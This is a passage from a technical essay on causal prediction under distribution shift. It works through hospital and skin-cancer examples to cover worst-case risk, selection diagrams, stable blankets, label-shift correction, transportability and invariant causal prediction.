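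For any rival predictor g and any environment Q in the set, the proof constructs a new environment Q′ that keeps the joint distribution of the parents and the outcome but redraws the remaining features independently of both. Q′ also belongs to the set, because the outcome's distribution given the parents has not changed. The remaining features carry no information about the outcome in Q′, so g cannot have lower risk there than the causal predictor. The causal predictor has the same risk in Q′ as in Q, since its risk depends only on the parents and the outcome. So for every environment Q, there is an environment Q′ in which g's risk is at least as high as the causal predictor's risk in Q.

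In the patient example, Q′ is a hospital whose laboratory mixes up the blood samples, so each patient's record shows another patient's marker. The risk of the full-feature predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 rises from 1/2 in the original hospital to 2 in this one, while the risk of the predictor that uses only the load is still 1.

The proof uses nothing about the parents except their invariance, so it applies equally to invariant feature sets that include non-causes, with the class of environments changed to match. The parents have a special claim when interventions can strike every variable except the outcome with any strength. Suppose the interventions set the load to x₁ and the marker to x₂. A linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ then has a risk of

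1 + ((1 − a)x₁ − bx₂)²

which grows without limit for some choice of x₁ and x₂ unless a = 1 and b = 0. The causal predictor is the only linear one with a finite worst case. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, stated this uniqueness result for linear causal functions, and *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* extends it to nonlinear ones. The connection is close enough for Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, to formulate causality itself as a problem of minimising risk.

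Christiansen and colleagues allow hidden common causes. Write the outcome as Y := f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ collects the noise and the hidden influences, with mean 0. The risk of a predictor g is then

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

Interventions on the features do not change ξ, so f has a risk of Var(ξ) in every environment. If one of the interventions makes the features independent of the hidden variables, the last term is zero in that environment, and no g can have a risk below Var(ξ) there. The causal function is therefore optimal in the worst case whenever the set includes at least one such intervention. In the surgical hospital, for example, the causal function X₁ has a risk of 2, and the regression 3X₁/2 has a risk of 5/2.

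In linear models, letting the features vary without limit in every direction has the same effect, because the squared term eventually outgrows the last one. If the interventions are limited and none of them removes the hidden influence, some other function may do better. Methods designed for shifts of limited size start from this possibility.

The argument so far concerns only the least favourable environment, and a predictor that is optimal there can still predict poorly in every environment. Suppose the hospital had recorded the marker but not the load. Severity then has no recorded parent, so the causal predictor assigns every patient the average severity, with a risk of 2. This risk stays the same when the assay changes, but the predictor is useless for deciding whom to treat first. The regression on the marker, 2X₂/3, has a risk of 2/3. Its risk reaches 2 if the variance of the assay's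 noise rises from 1 to 4, so the causal predictor does better only when that variance exceeds 4.

A causal predictor can also do better on average if environments differ enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear model in which a feature responds to the outcome with a strength that varies randomly between environments. If the strength averages zero, a predictor fitted to the pooled data never does better on average than one based on the causes. If the average is not zero, the same holds once the variance is large enough. In the patient example, suppose the marker's response to severity averages 1 across hospitals, with variance s². The average risk of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is then 1/2 + s²/2, so predicting from the load alone is better once s² exceeds 1. That much variation, with a standard deviation larger than the mean, would be very unusual for a medical test.

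### Four features and a growing shift

How large a shift has to be before the causes alone are the better choice can be worked out exactly in an example by Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*. They motivate it with skin cancer, which has causes such as exposure to the sun and produces visible symptoms. Two features are causes of the outcome and two are effects:

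X₁ := U₁ + m₁

X₂ := U₂ + m₂

Y := X₁ + X₂ + U

X₃ := Y + U₃ + m₃

X₄ := Y + U₄ + m₄

The noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The constants m₁ to m₄ can all be 0 in the training environment. In the new environment m₁, m₂ and m₃ equal t, while m₄ is still 0.

The causal predictor is X₁ + X₂. Its error is U, so its risk is 1 in both environments, whatever the value of t.

To find the best linear predictor from all four features, notice that the training data contain three readings of Y. The sum X₁ + X₂ equals Y − U, and the others are X₃ = Y + U₃ and X₄ = Y + U₄. Their errors are independent and equally variable, so the best linear combination gives them equal weight:

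(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3

The error is (U − U₃ − U₄)/3, which has a variance of 3/9. The full-feature predictor therefore has a risk of 1/3 in training, a third of the causal predictor's. In the new environment X₃ reads too high by t, the error becomes (U − U₃ − U₄ − t)/3, and the risk is

1/3 + t²/9

The full-feature predictor's risk exceeds the causal predictor's risk of 1 only when t is greater than about 2.45 (t² > 6). Its risk is 0.44 at t = 1, 0.78 at t = 2, and 2.11 at t = 4.

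The shifts in X₁ and X₂ contribute nothing to these risks, because they raise the outcome as well as the features and both predictors track that rise. All of the increase in risk comes from the change in the mechanism for X₃, and this makes the size of a shift hard to judge from the features alone. The average of X₃ rises by 3t, of which 2t comes from the rise in the outcome. At the break-even point, the average has risen by more than 7, or nearly four of the feature's standard deviations in the training data. An analyst who saw a feature move that far would probably stop trusting the full-feature predictor, although it is still the more accurate of the two up to that point.

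The causal predictor also loses information by discarding X₄ unnecessarily, since the mechanism of X₄ stays the same here. Its advantage is that it protects against the shift however large t is.

### Does robustness require causal knowledge?

Causal knowledge can make a predictor robust. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the converse for a demanding kind of robustness, showing that a predictor this robust must contain causal knowledge.

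A small example makes this plausible. In the original hospital, the best prediction of severity from the marker was 2X₂/3. Suppose a new reagent adds 3 to every patient's marker. If severity causes the marker, the right prediction is now 2(X₂ − 3)/3. If the marker is instead a toxin that causes severity, raising it makes patients sicker, and 2X₂/3 is still right. The old records fit both accounts equally well, so predicting correctly after this change and similar ones requires information about the direction of causation that the records lack.

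Richens and Everitt consider an agent that uses observations to make a decision, aiming to maximise a utility. For a predictor, the decision is the predicted value and the utility is the negative of the loss. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest attainable in the same environment. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding a constant to it. The agent must also handle mixtures, which apply different local interventions with given probabilities.

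The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on the variables in the environment, including hidden variables and the outcome, and that it is told what the intervention is. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, a condition that fits prediction but excludes most control problems. The best decision rule must depend on the distribution of the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The theorem covers almost all environments, with exceptions only for exact coincidences in the parameters, such as when a variable affects the spread of the utility but never its average.

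Under these conditions, the decisions of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but positive, they determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

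The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. For example, an agent might bet on whether a patient is severely or mildly ill without seeing the patient. The agent knows that setting the load to high makes 80% of patients severely ill, but an observer does not. The observer tells the agent that someone will set the load to high with probability q and will otherwise make the illness mild. The probability of a severe case is then 0.8q, so the best bet switches from mild to severe at q = 0.625. The observer finds this switch by trying different values of q, then recovers the 80% by calculating 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

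A similar mixture shows how many patients are severe cases when the load is low. If the two numbers differ, the load affects severity. The full proof repeats this step for each variable further upstream until the whole model is known.

A learning method can only use information from its data and assumptions. If these don't determine whether the marker causes severity or the reverse, no method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts in question, however large its model. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of transfer.

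The theorem defines robustness by regret, a stricter standard than stability, so it doesn't apply to every predictor that survives a shift. In the four-feature example, someone who knew t could subtract it from X₃ and reach a risk of 1/3 in every environment. The causal predictor has a risk of 1, so its regret is 2/3 at every value of t. It is stable but not robust in the theorem's sense, and knowing which features are parents is far less than knowing the whole model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less.

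A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections. The first is that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about them directly. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. The second objection is that "world model" suggests a component inside the agent, while the theorem only shows that an observer can reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions. This seems right, and Richens and Everitt claim no more than that with their phrase "informationally equivalent". The consequence for training data does not depend on how the agent stores what it knows.

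Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals, and shows that an agent concerned only with the next step does not need to learn how its environment responds to actions.

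*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes low regret on average rather than in every case, and allows agents to randomize their choices. The agent bets on whether an action will lead to a given state more than k times in n attempts. An observer can use these bets to estimate the probability of that transition. One part of the average error shrinks like 1/√n, and the other is proportional to the average regret. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, these probabilities are interventional. They are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it.

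When the agent sees only part of its environment, even the transition probabilities may be impossible to recover, because different hidden processes can lead to the same behaviour. Nayebi proves that the agent still needs a memory that separates histories with different futures, but only when its tasks test the difference. For example, an agent trained in hospitals that all use the same assay doesn't need to learn what a different assay would do.

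## Which features besides causes stay reliable?

In the four-feature example, the causal predictor left out X₄, an effect of the outcome, although X₄'s mechanism was the same in both environments. An analyst who knows the causal graph and the shift set can tell that X₄ is safe to use and that the other effect, X₃, is not.

### Adding the shift to the graph

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) represent the differences between two environments inside the causal graph. For each mechanism that may differ, they add a node with an arrow to the variable it determines, and they call the result a selection diagram. Kostin and colleagues use one extra node for all the shifts, which is enough here. This shift node, S, labels the environment, say 0 for the original hospital and 1 for the new one. An arrow from S to a variable means only that the variable's mechanism might differ. A missing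 arrow is the stronger assumption, because it means the mechanism is the same in both environments.

A feature set is invariant if the outcome is independent of S given those features, because P(y | x) is then the same for S = 0 and S = 1. We can check this from the graph alone using a criterion called d-separation, which builds on three small graphs.

In the chain S → X₁ → Y, the new hospital's patients have higher bacterial loads, which make them sicker. Severity therefore depends on the hospital, but not among patients with the same load, because conditioning on X₁ blocks the path.

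In the fork "grey hair ← age → hip fracture", people with grey hair break their hips more often because they are older. Among people of the same age the connection disappears, so conditioning on age blocks this path too.

In the collider Y → X₂ ← S, by contrast, the path is closed until we condition on the marker X₂. In the earlier example, the new reagent adds 3 to every marker reading but has no effect on how ill anyone is, so severity and hospital are independent. Yet if two patients have the same reading, the one in the new hospital is probably less ill, because 3 units of that reading came from the reagent. Conditioning on an effect of the marker, such as an alarm that sounds at high readings, also opens the path, though to a lesser degree.

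Longer paths can combine chains, forks and colliders. A set of features blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. If a set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution compatible with the graph. So a feature set is invariant if it d-separates the outcome from the shift node.

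Features that do not d-separate the target from S can still have a stable relationship with it by coincidence. For example, the marker alone does not d-separate severity from S when both the loads and the assay change. Yet if the variance of the load rises from 1 to 4 and that of the assay's noise rises from 1 to 2.5, the slope of severity on the marker is still 2/3. The spread around the line changes in this example, but other coincidences can leave the entire conditional distribution unchanged. Analysts usually rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

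### Keeping the unshifted effect

In the four-feature example, the new environment adds t to X₁, X₂ and X₃, so the shift node S has arrows to those three features. S connects to the outcome Y through the chains S → X₁ → Y and S → X₂ → Y and through the collider path S → X₃ ← Y. Conditioning on both causes, X₁ and X₂, blocks the chains, and the collider path stays blocked as long as X₃ is left out. X₄ is not on any path between S and Y, and adding it doesn't open one, so the set {X₁, X₂, X₄} is invariant.

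The training data contain two equally noisy readings of Y in this set, X₁ + X₂ = Y − U and X₄ = Y + U₄. The best predictor gives them equal weight:

(X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2

Its error is (U₄ − U)/2, with variance 1/2. The error doesn't depend on t, so the risk is 1/2 in every environment, half that of the causal predictor. The full-feature predictor has risk 1/3 + t²/9, which exceeds 1/2 when t is greater than √1.5, or about 1.22.

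| Predictor | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

The new break-even point is reached when the average of X₃ has risen by less than two standard deviations, as measured in the training data. The rise had to be nearly four when the alternative was to use the causes alone, so a much more ordinary shift is now enough to justify dropping X₃.

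X₄ cannot replace a cause, however. Using only X₁ and X₄ leaves the chain S → X₂ → Y open. The best predictor in training is then (X₁ + 2X₄)/3, and its risk in the new environment is 2/3 + t²/9. The missing cause can also go unnoticed. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) prove in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* that an incomplete set of causes can be invariant across all the training environments and still fail later. For example, if the training hospitals differ only in X₁, predicting from X₁ alone gives a risk of 2 in all of them, but a risk of 2 + t² in a hospital where X₂ has also risen by t.

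### The stable blanket

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, turned this reasoning into a general recipe. Without any shift, the useful features are the outcome's parents, its children, and the children's other parents. Given this set, called the Markov blanket, no other feature adds information about the outcome. The other parents are included because they help to interpret the children. For instance, aspirin doesn't cause lung cancer, but knowing that a patient takes it helps a doctor interpret the patient's chest pain.

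When some mechanisms shift, the recipe is to remove every child of the outcome whose mechanism shifts, along with all descendants of that child. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining features that makes the rest of them uninformative. It consists of the outcome's parents, its remaining children, and the parents of those children. Kostin and colleagues give a formula for the largest invariant set:

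I = all features \ ⋃ De(X), taken over every X in Ch(Y) ∩ shift set

Ch(Y) is the set of children of the outcome Y, and De(X) is X together with its descendants. With unlimited data, the largest set and the stable blanket give the same predictions, because the extra features in the largest set add no information about Y beyond what the stable blanket provides. The stable blanket has fewer features, so it is easier to fit when the sample is small.

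Both results assume that the outcome's own mechanism does not shift and that the features and the outcome have no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, Pfister and colleagues prove that no other set of features with a stable regression function has a lower mean squared error than the stable blanket. The stable blanket equals the Markov blanket if nothing shifts, and contains only the outcome's parents if every feature's mechanism shifts. The worst-case argument for causal predictors concerns the latter case.

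Ordinary regression can approach the stable blanket without anyone drawing a graph. Suppose each hospital's reagent adds its own constant to the marker, and these constants have variance v across the training hospitals. From an example by Pfister and colleagues, the regression of severity on load and marker in the pooled data is

((1 + v)X₁ + X₂)/(2 + v)

With v = 0 this is the familiar (X₁ + X₂)/2, and with v = 8 the marker's weight is only 0.1. Pfister and colleagues prove that in linear models the weights on features outside the stable blanket go to zero as the shifts in training grow. If the training shifts are mild, larger shifts later can cause errors. With v = 1 the marker keeps a weight of 1/3, so if a hospital's reagent adds 6 to the marker, the predictions there are too high by 2 on average.

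### Hidden common causes

The earlier example with unrecorded age shows why these results assume there are no hidden common causes. The new hospital's patients were infected in a different way, so the diagram has the paths S → X₁ → Y and S → X₁ ← A → Y, where X₁ is the load and A is age. Leaving the load out keeps the first path open, and conditioning on it opens the second, where it is a collider. So no set of features is invariant, including the empty set and the set containing only the outcome's one recorded parent.

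Hidden common causes can make it hard to choose between invariant sets. Kostin and colleagues note that, with d features, there may then be as many as 2^(d/4) invariant sets that cannot be enlarged. For 40 features, that is up to 1,024 candidates instead of one.

There are also alternatives to choosing features. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so S has an arrow to aspirin. Conditioning on aspirin use opens the path from S through smoking to cancer, and so does conditioning on chest pain, which is a descendant of aspirin use. The only invariant feature set is the empty one, and with no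 features the model assigns every patient the same probability of cancer.

Their alternative, graph surgery, predicts as though someone had assigned each patient's aspirin use from outside, without regard to smoking. By the rules for interventions,

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Neither factor on the right depends on prescribing habits. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer and that, among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it report pain. A patient on aspirin who reports pain then has cancer with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.40. If the figures without aspirin are 80% and 20%, a patient who reports pain but takes no aspirin has cancer with probability 0.31. The predictor accounts for aspirin's effect on pain but not for the link between aspirin prescriptions and smoking, which would change from one hospital to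 the next.

Graph surgery works only if the interventional distribution can be computed from the training records. That is possible here, but not in the example with unrecorded age, because we cannot separate the effect of the load from that of age using those records. Subbaswamy and colleagues use an existing algorithm to check whether the distribution can be computed.

### Predicting causes from effects

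If the outcome itself is in the shift set, an arrow runs from S straight to Y and no feature set can block it. This is common in diagnosis, because the frequency of a disease varies by place and season. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that P(x | y), the distribution of the features given the outcome, may still stay fixed. They call prediction from effects to causes "anticausal" and give the example of recognising handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. The mechanism here is the distribution of images for a given digit, and there is no reason for it to change when 7s become more common. P(y | x) does change, because by Bayes' rule it depends on how common each digit is.

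A medical test shows how large the change can be. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and gives a negative result for 90% of people without it (its specificity). If 10% of patients have the disease, true positives make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all patients and false positives 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so a patient who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the disease. If 40% of patients have it, true positives make up 36% and false positives 6%, so the chance is 86%. The biology and the test are unchanged, but a model that learned from the first group would still predict 50% for patients who test positive in the second.

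The repair is simple if the new frequencies are known. Let p stand for the old environment and q for the new one. Under label shift, where the distribution of the features given the outcome stays the same,

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y)/p(y)

For a positive test, disease gets the weight 0.4/0.1 = 4 and health gets 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Multiplying the old probabilities of 0.5 by these weights gives 2 and 1/3, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives disease a probability of 0.86. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) states that the answer is exact if the old model's probabilities were exact. Otherwise, the error carries over. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that this error stays the same size in log odds, although it may grow or shrink as a probability.

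Usually nobody knows the new label frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate them from unlabelled data. In their example, a pneumonia model is trained on patients of whom 0.1% had the disease, and one January it flags 5% of patients. The model hasn't changed, so its inputs must have. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to flag too few cases once it becomes more common.

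The medical test works the same way. If a fraction q of patients have the disease, the share of positive results is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. A hospital that sees 42% positive results can solve for q and get 0.40 without confirming any diagnoses. With more than two classes, the same calculation involves inverting the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns each class to cases of each true class.

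Lipton and colleagues assume that label shift holds, that the training data include every class that occurs in the new environment, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but its predictions must vary with the outcome. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the share of cases classified as positive is 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the true share of positives, so an error of one percentage point in the classified share becomes an error of five points in q. If both are 50%, the classified share is one half whatever the value of q, so q can't be estimated from it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes a maximum-likelihood alternative that performs well in practice, especially with a calibrated classifier.

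Label shift is also easy to assume when it doesn't hold. Suppose the disease rate is still 10% but the new hospital's test has a specificity of only 70%. Then 36% of results are positive, and the formula, which assumes the test is unchanged, gives a disease rate of q = 0.325. The corrected probability of disease after a positive result is then 0.81, which is further from the true value of 0.25 than the old model's 0.50. Unlabelled data from this test cannot reveal the mistake. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) reports a related failure on tumour data. The new site's annotation standard could not represent one of the classes. The study's estimation and detection methods missed this, and the correction had to come from the site's documentation.

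Schölkopf and colleagues tested the underlying claim that a mechanism carries no information about the distribution of its inputs. If the claim is right, extra examples without outcomes should not help a learner when the features cause the outcome, because P(x) contains no information about P(y | x), but they may help when the features are effects of the outcome. The researchers sorted published benchmark data sets by causal direction before looking at the results. In regression, the extra examples reduced the error in all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.016, the lowest value their test can give with seven data sets) and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones. The samples are small and the sorting was a matter of judgement, but *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results in language processing.

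### Transport and its limits

With an invariant feature set, the analyst can use P(y | x) unchanged in the new environment. The label-shift correction instead combines P(x | y) from the old environment with outcome frequencies from the new one. Pearl and Bareinboim treat both kinds of transfer as parts of one problem. They call a quantity transportable if the available data from the two environments determine it uniquely in every model that fits the selection diagram. They were mainly interested in applying experimental results to new populations.

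In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If only the age distribution differs, they can take the trial's effect at each age and average these effects using New York's age distribution. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 points in people under 60 and by 30 points in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles and 50% in New York are over 60, the average effect is 16 points in Los Angeles and 20 in New York.

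Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency, a proxy for age, instead of age, and that proficiency differs between the cities. If this is only because New Yorkers of every age are more proficient, the effect is 16 points in both cities and reweighting would introduce an error. If New Yorkers differ in age, the Los Angeles figure needs adjusting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the analyst must know which mechanism differs to choose the right formula. Once the analyst has drawn that knowledge as a selection diagram, the choice is mechanical. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a graphical criterion that works for any such diagram.

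Even when the data do not determine the quantity, they may still limit it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) compute the highest risk a predictor could have in any new environment that is consistent with the diagram and the training data. For discrete variables, they search over the probabilities of a finite set of rules. If X and Y are binary and X is the only parent of Y, for example, the hidden factors can only select one of four rules for each case: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. Two environments that share a mechanism must have the same probabilities for its rules.

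The paper applies this to a graph like the one with unrecorded age, where no feature set is invariant. Two training environments each share one mechanism with the new environment. The rule "predict the opposite of X" is wrong in at most about a tenth of cases in both training environments, and its error rate in the new environment can be at most 18%. This guarantee is usable, whereas a search for invariant features would have found nothing.

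Another example shows that a predictor can be safe without being invariant. An outcome depends on ten binary causes and one hidden factor. A feature W tracks the hidden factor closely in training but is unrelated to it in the new environment. Another feature, Z, copies the outcome nine times in ten and otherwise copies W. In the new environment, the error rate is 49% when predicting from the causes and W, 20% from the causes alone, and 4% from Z alone. Because the causes also shift, {Z} does not d-separate the outcome from the shift node, and the error rate of predicting from Z varies between environments. It never exceeds 10%, however, because Z equals the outcome at least nine times in ten whatever happens to the causes and W.

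All these methods require someone to supply a diagram first. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that it is harder to know which mechanisms two populations share than to know the causal graph of one. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) searched for methods that make clinical prediction models carry over to new populations. Of the 1,761 articles they found, 18 qualified, and only some of those used causal knowledge. They report that developers of clinical models rarely use selection diagrams or similar tools.

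## Can stable features be found without knowing the causal graph?

A selection diagram shows which features are safe to use, but someone has to draw it first. An alternative is to compare data from several environments. If a set of features predicts severity in the same way at every hospital studied, that set may well include the causes of severity. Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction, which needs no graph and no record of what differs between the environments.

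### Testing every subset

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the outcome has the same conditional distribution given that subset in every environment. Use a fixed error level α, such as 5%.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that all the remaining subsets share.

To illustrate, the table gives the distribution of severity in the three hospitals from the first example for each subset of load (X₁) and marker (X₂).

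| Features | Original hospital | More variable loads | Noisier assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 5 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| X₁ | mean x₁, variance 1 | mean x₁, variance 1 | mean x₁, variance 1 |
| X₂ | mean 2x₂/3, variance 2/3 | mean 5x₂/6, variance 5/6 | mean x₂/3, variance 4/3 |
| X₁ and X₂ | mean (x₁ + x₂)/2, variance 1/2 | mean (x₁ + x₂)/2, variance 1/2 | mean (4x₁ + x₂)/5, variance 4/5 |

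Only the second row is the same in all three hospitals. With enough patients, the test rejects every other subset, and the procedure returns the load, which is the only true cause.

The procedure rests on an invariance assumption. In the linear version, there is a set of features S* and a set of coefficients γ such that, in every environment,

Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε, summed over k in S*

where μ is a constant. The noise ε is independent of the features in S* and has the same distribution everywhere, while the features themselves may have any distribution at all. The outcome's parents satisfy this assumption if the outcome's equation is linear, no environment intervenes on the outcome and no hidden common cause links it to its parents. Other sets may satisfy it too.

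A short argument then limits the risk of naming a false cause. Let S* be the set of parents. The output is the intersection of all the subsets that survive the test, so if S* survives, the output can't contain anything outside S*. The hypothesis tested for S* is true, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Hence

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

Only an error in testing S* can break the guarantee, so the analyst can run thousands of tests at the 5% level without correcting for their number. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many stable features the procedure misses, so even a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it.

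For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The more exact one fits a regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, the procedure wrongly identified a variable as a cause in at most about 5% of runs, as intended, while every competing method had error rates of 40% or more in some systems. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 systems, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

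### Which environments reveal the causes

If the analyst has data only from the original hospital and the one with the noisier assay, severity has the same distribution in both, so the empty set survives and the procedure returns nothing. With data from the original hospital and the one with more variable loads, the surviving sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so the procedure returns the load as before. A change to an effect of the outcome can only rule that effect out as a cause. The procedure can find a cause only if some environment changes it, directly or through something further upstream.

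*What Environment Invariance Identifies* separates two conditions that researchers often combine when they call environments "sufficiently diverse". The first is that any subset of features missing a parent of the outcome gives different predictions in at least two environments. The second is that any subset containing a direct or indirect effect of the outcome does too. If both hold, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all the parents and none of the effects. Invariant causal prediction needs only the first condition, because every invariant subset then includes all the parents, and the set of parents alone is also invariant.

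Peters and colleagues give designs that meet this condition in linear models with normal noise. One is to intervene separately on every feature, either by fixing it at a value other than its usual average or by changing its noise. Another needs only one extra environment, in which the noise of all the features changes at once by independent random amounts. If one parent is directly affected by all the others, intervening on that parent alone is enough to identify all the parents, except in rare cases where the coefficients happen to cancel.

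Changes in two causes can cancel out. In the four-feature example, suppose a second training environment raises X₁ by 1 and lowers X₂ by 1. The outcome is the sum of the two plus noise, so its distribution doesn't change. The empty set is therefore not rejected, and the procedure returns no features even though both causes changed. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* points out that a non-linear mechanism can also hide a cause. If the outcome levels off at high values of one parent, an environment that pushes that parent high enough will hide changes in the others.

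Analysts can also make environments by splitting a single data set, provided they split on something the outcome does not affect. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils to find what determines whether a pupil earns a bachelor's degree. They compared pupils who lived less than ten miles from a four-year college with those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 recorded attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. For each attribute, they combined the confidence intervals from these subsets. Only two of the combined intervals excluded zero, those for the pupil's test score and for having a father without a college degree. Both are plausible causes, but there was no way to check them.

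### A trial on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues could check their answers in a second data set, which records the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lack one gene. If the method identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, the activity of B in a strain without A, if there is one, shows whether the claim was right.

The ordinary yeast served as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To keep the validation data out of the training data, the researchers divided the deletion strains into three groups and tested each potential cause using only the two groups that did not include its deletion. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting the target would be an intervention on the outcome. There were too many subsets of the 6,170 genes to test them all, so the researchers used a standard regression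 method to pick ten candidates for each target and tested subsets of up to three of these, or 176 subsets per target. They set the error level at 1%, corrected for the number of deleted genes, discarded targets for which no subset fitted well, and kept only results with a single identified cause.

The method found eight pairs, and the deletion strains confirmed six. Random guessing would succeed 9.2% of the time. Four other methods each had only one or two confirmed effects among their eight strongest pairs. Loosening the requirement for a good fit produced 21 pairs, of which nine were confirmed.

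This is good evidence that the procedure can avoid false claims in messy data, where its assumptions surely don't hold exactly. But there were only eight checks, each based on one sample. An effect counted as confirmed if the target's activity fell among the highest or lowest 1% of values in ordinary yeast, which would happen by chance for about 2% of unaffected genes. Indirect effects also counted. By the same standard, roughly 800,000 of the nine million testable pairs show an effect, so the method found almost none of them. The experiment also tested claims about causes and didn't measure how well a gene's activity could be predicted in a new strain.

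### From causes to predictions

The guarantee is of limited use for prediction because the procedure can satisfy it and still leave out causes. Suppose the training environments in the four-feature example differ only in X₁. A subset is then invariant if and only if it contains X₁, so eight of the 16 subsets are invariant. X₁ is the only feature that all eight share, so the procedure returns {X₁}.

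This causal claim is correct, but it is a poor basis for prediction. Predicting from X₁ alone has a risk of 2 + t² in the new environment, where the other cause shifts too. This risk grows without limit and exceeds the full-feature predictor's risk of 1/3 + t²/9 at every value of t. At t = 2, the risks are 6 and 0.78. The worst-case argument for causal predictors applies only to the complete set of parents.

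An analyst could predict from one of the surviving subsets instead of their intersection. But {X₁, X₂} and the set of all four features both survive, and the analyst can't tell from the training data which is safer.

The procedure often returns the empty set, which identifies no stable features. Ni (2026) notes in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that environments with little relevant variation leave many subsets unrejected, so their intersection may be small or empty. Hidden common causes also lead to an empty result. In the example with unrecorded age, no subset is invariant across the original hospital and the one where most infections come from surgery, so the test eventually rejects them all and the procedure returns the empty set by convention. It is worth checking which happened. If the empty set survived the test, the environments are too alike, but if no subset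 survived, the model is wrong.

Peters and colleagues also describe a weaker test that tolerates some hidden common causes. It asks for coefficients that give errors with the same distribution in every environment, and drops the requirement that the errors be independent of the features. The age example shows why this can work. If an analyst predicts severity as g times the load, the variance of the error is

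6 − 6g + 2g² in the original hospital

4 − 4g + 2g² in the surgical hospital

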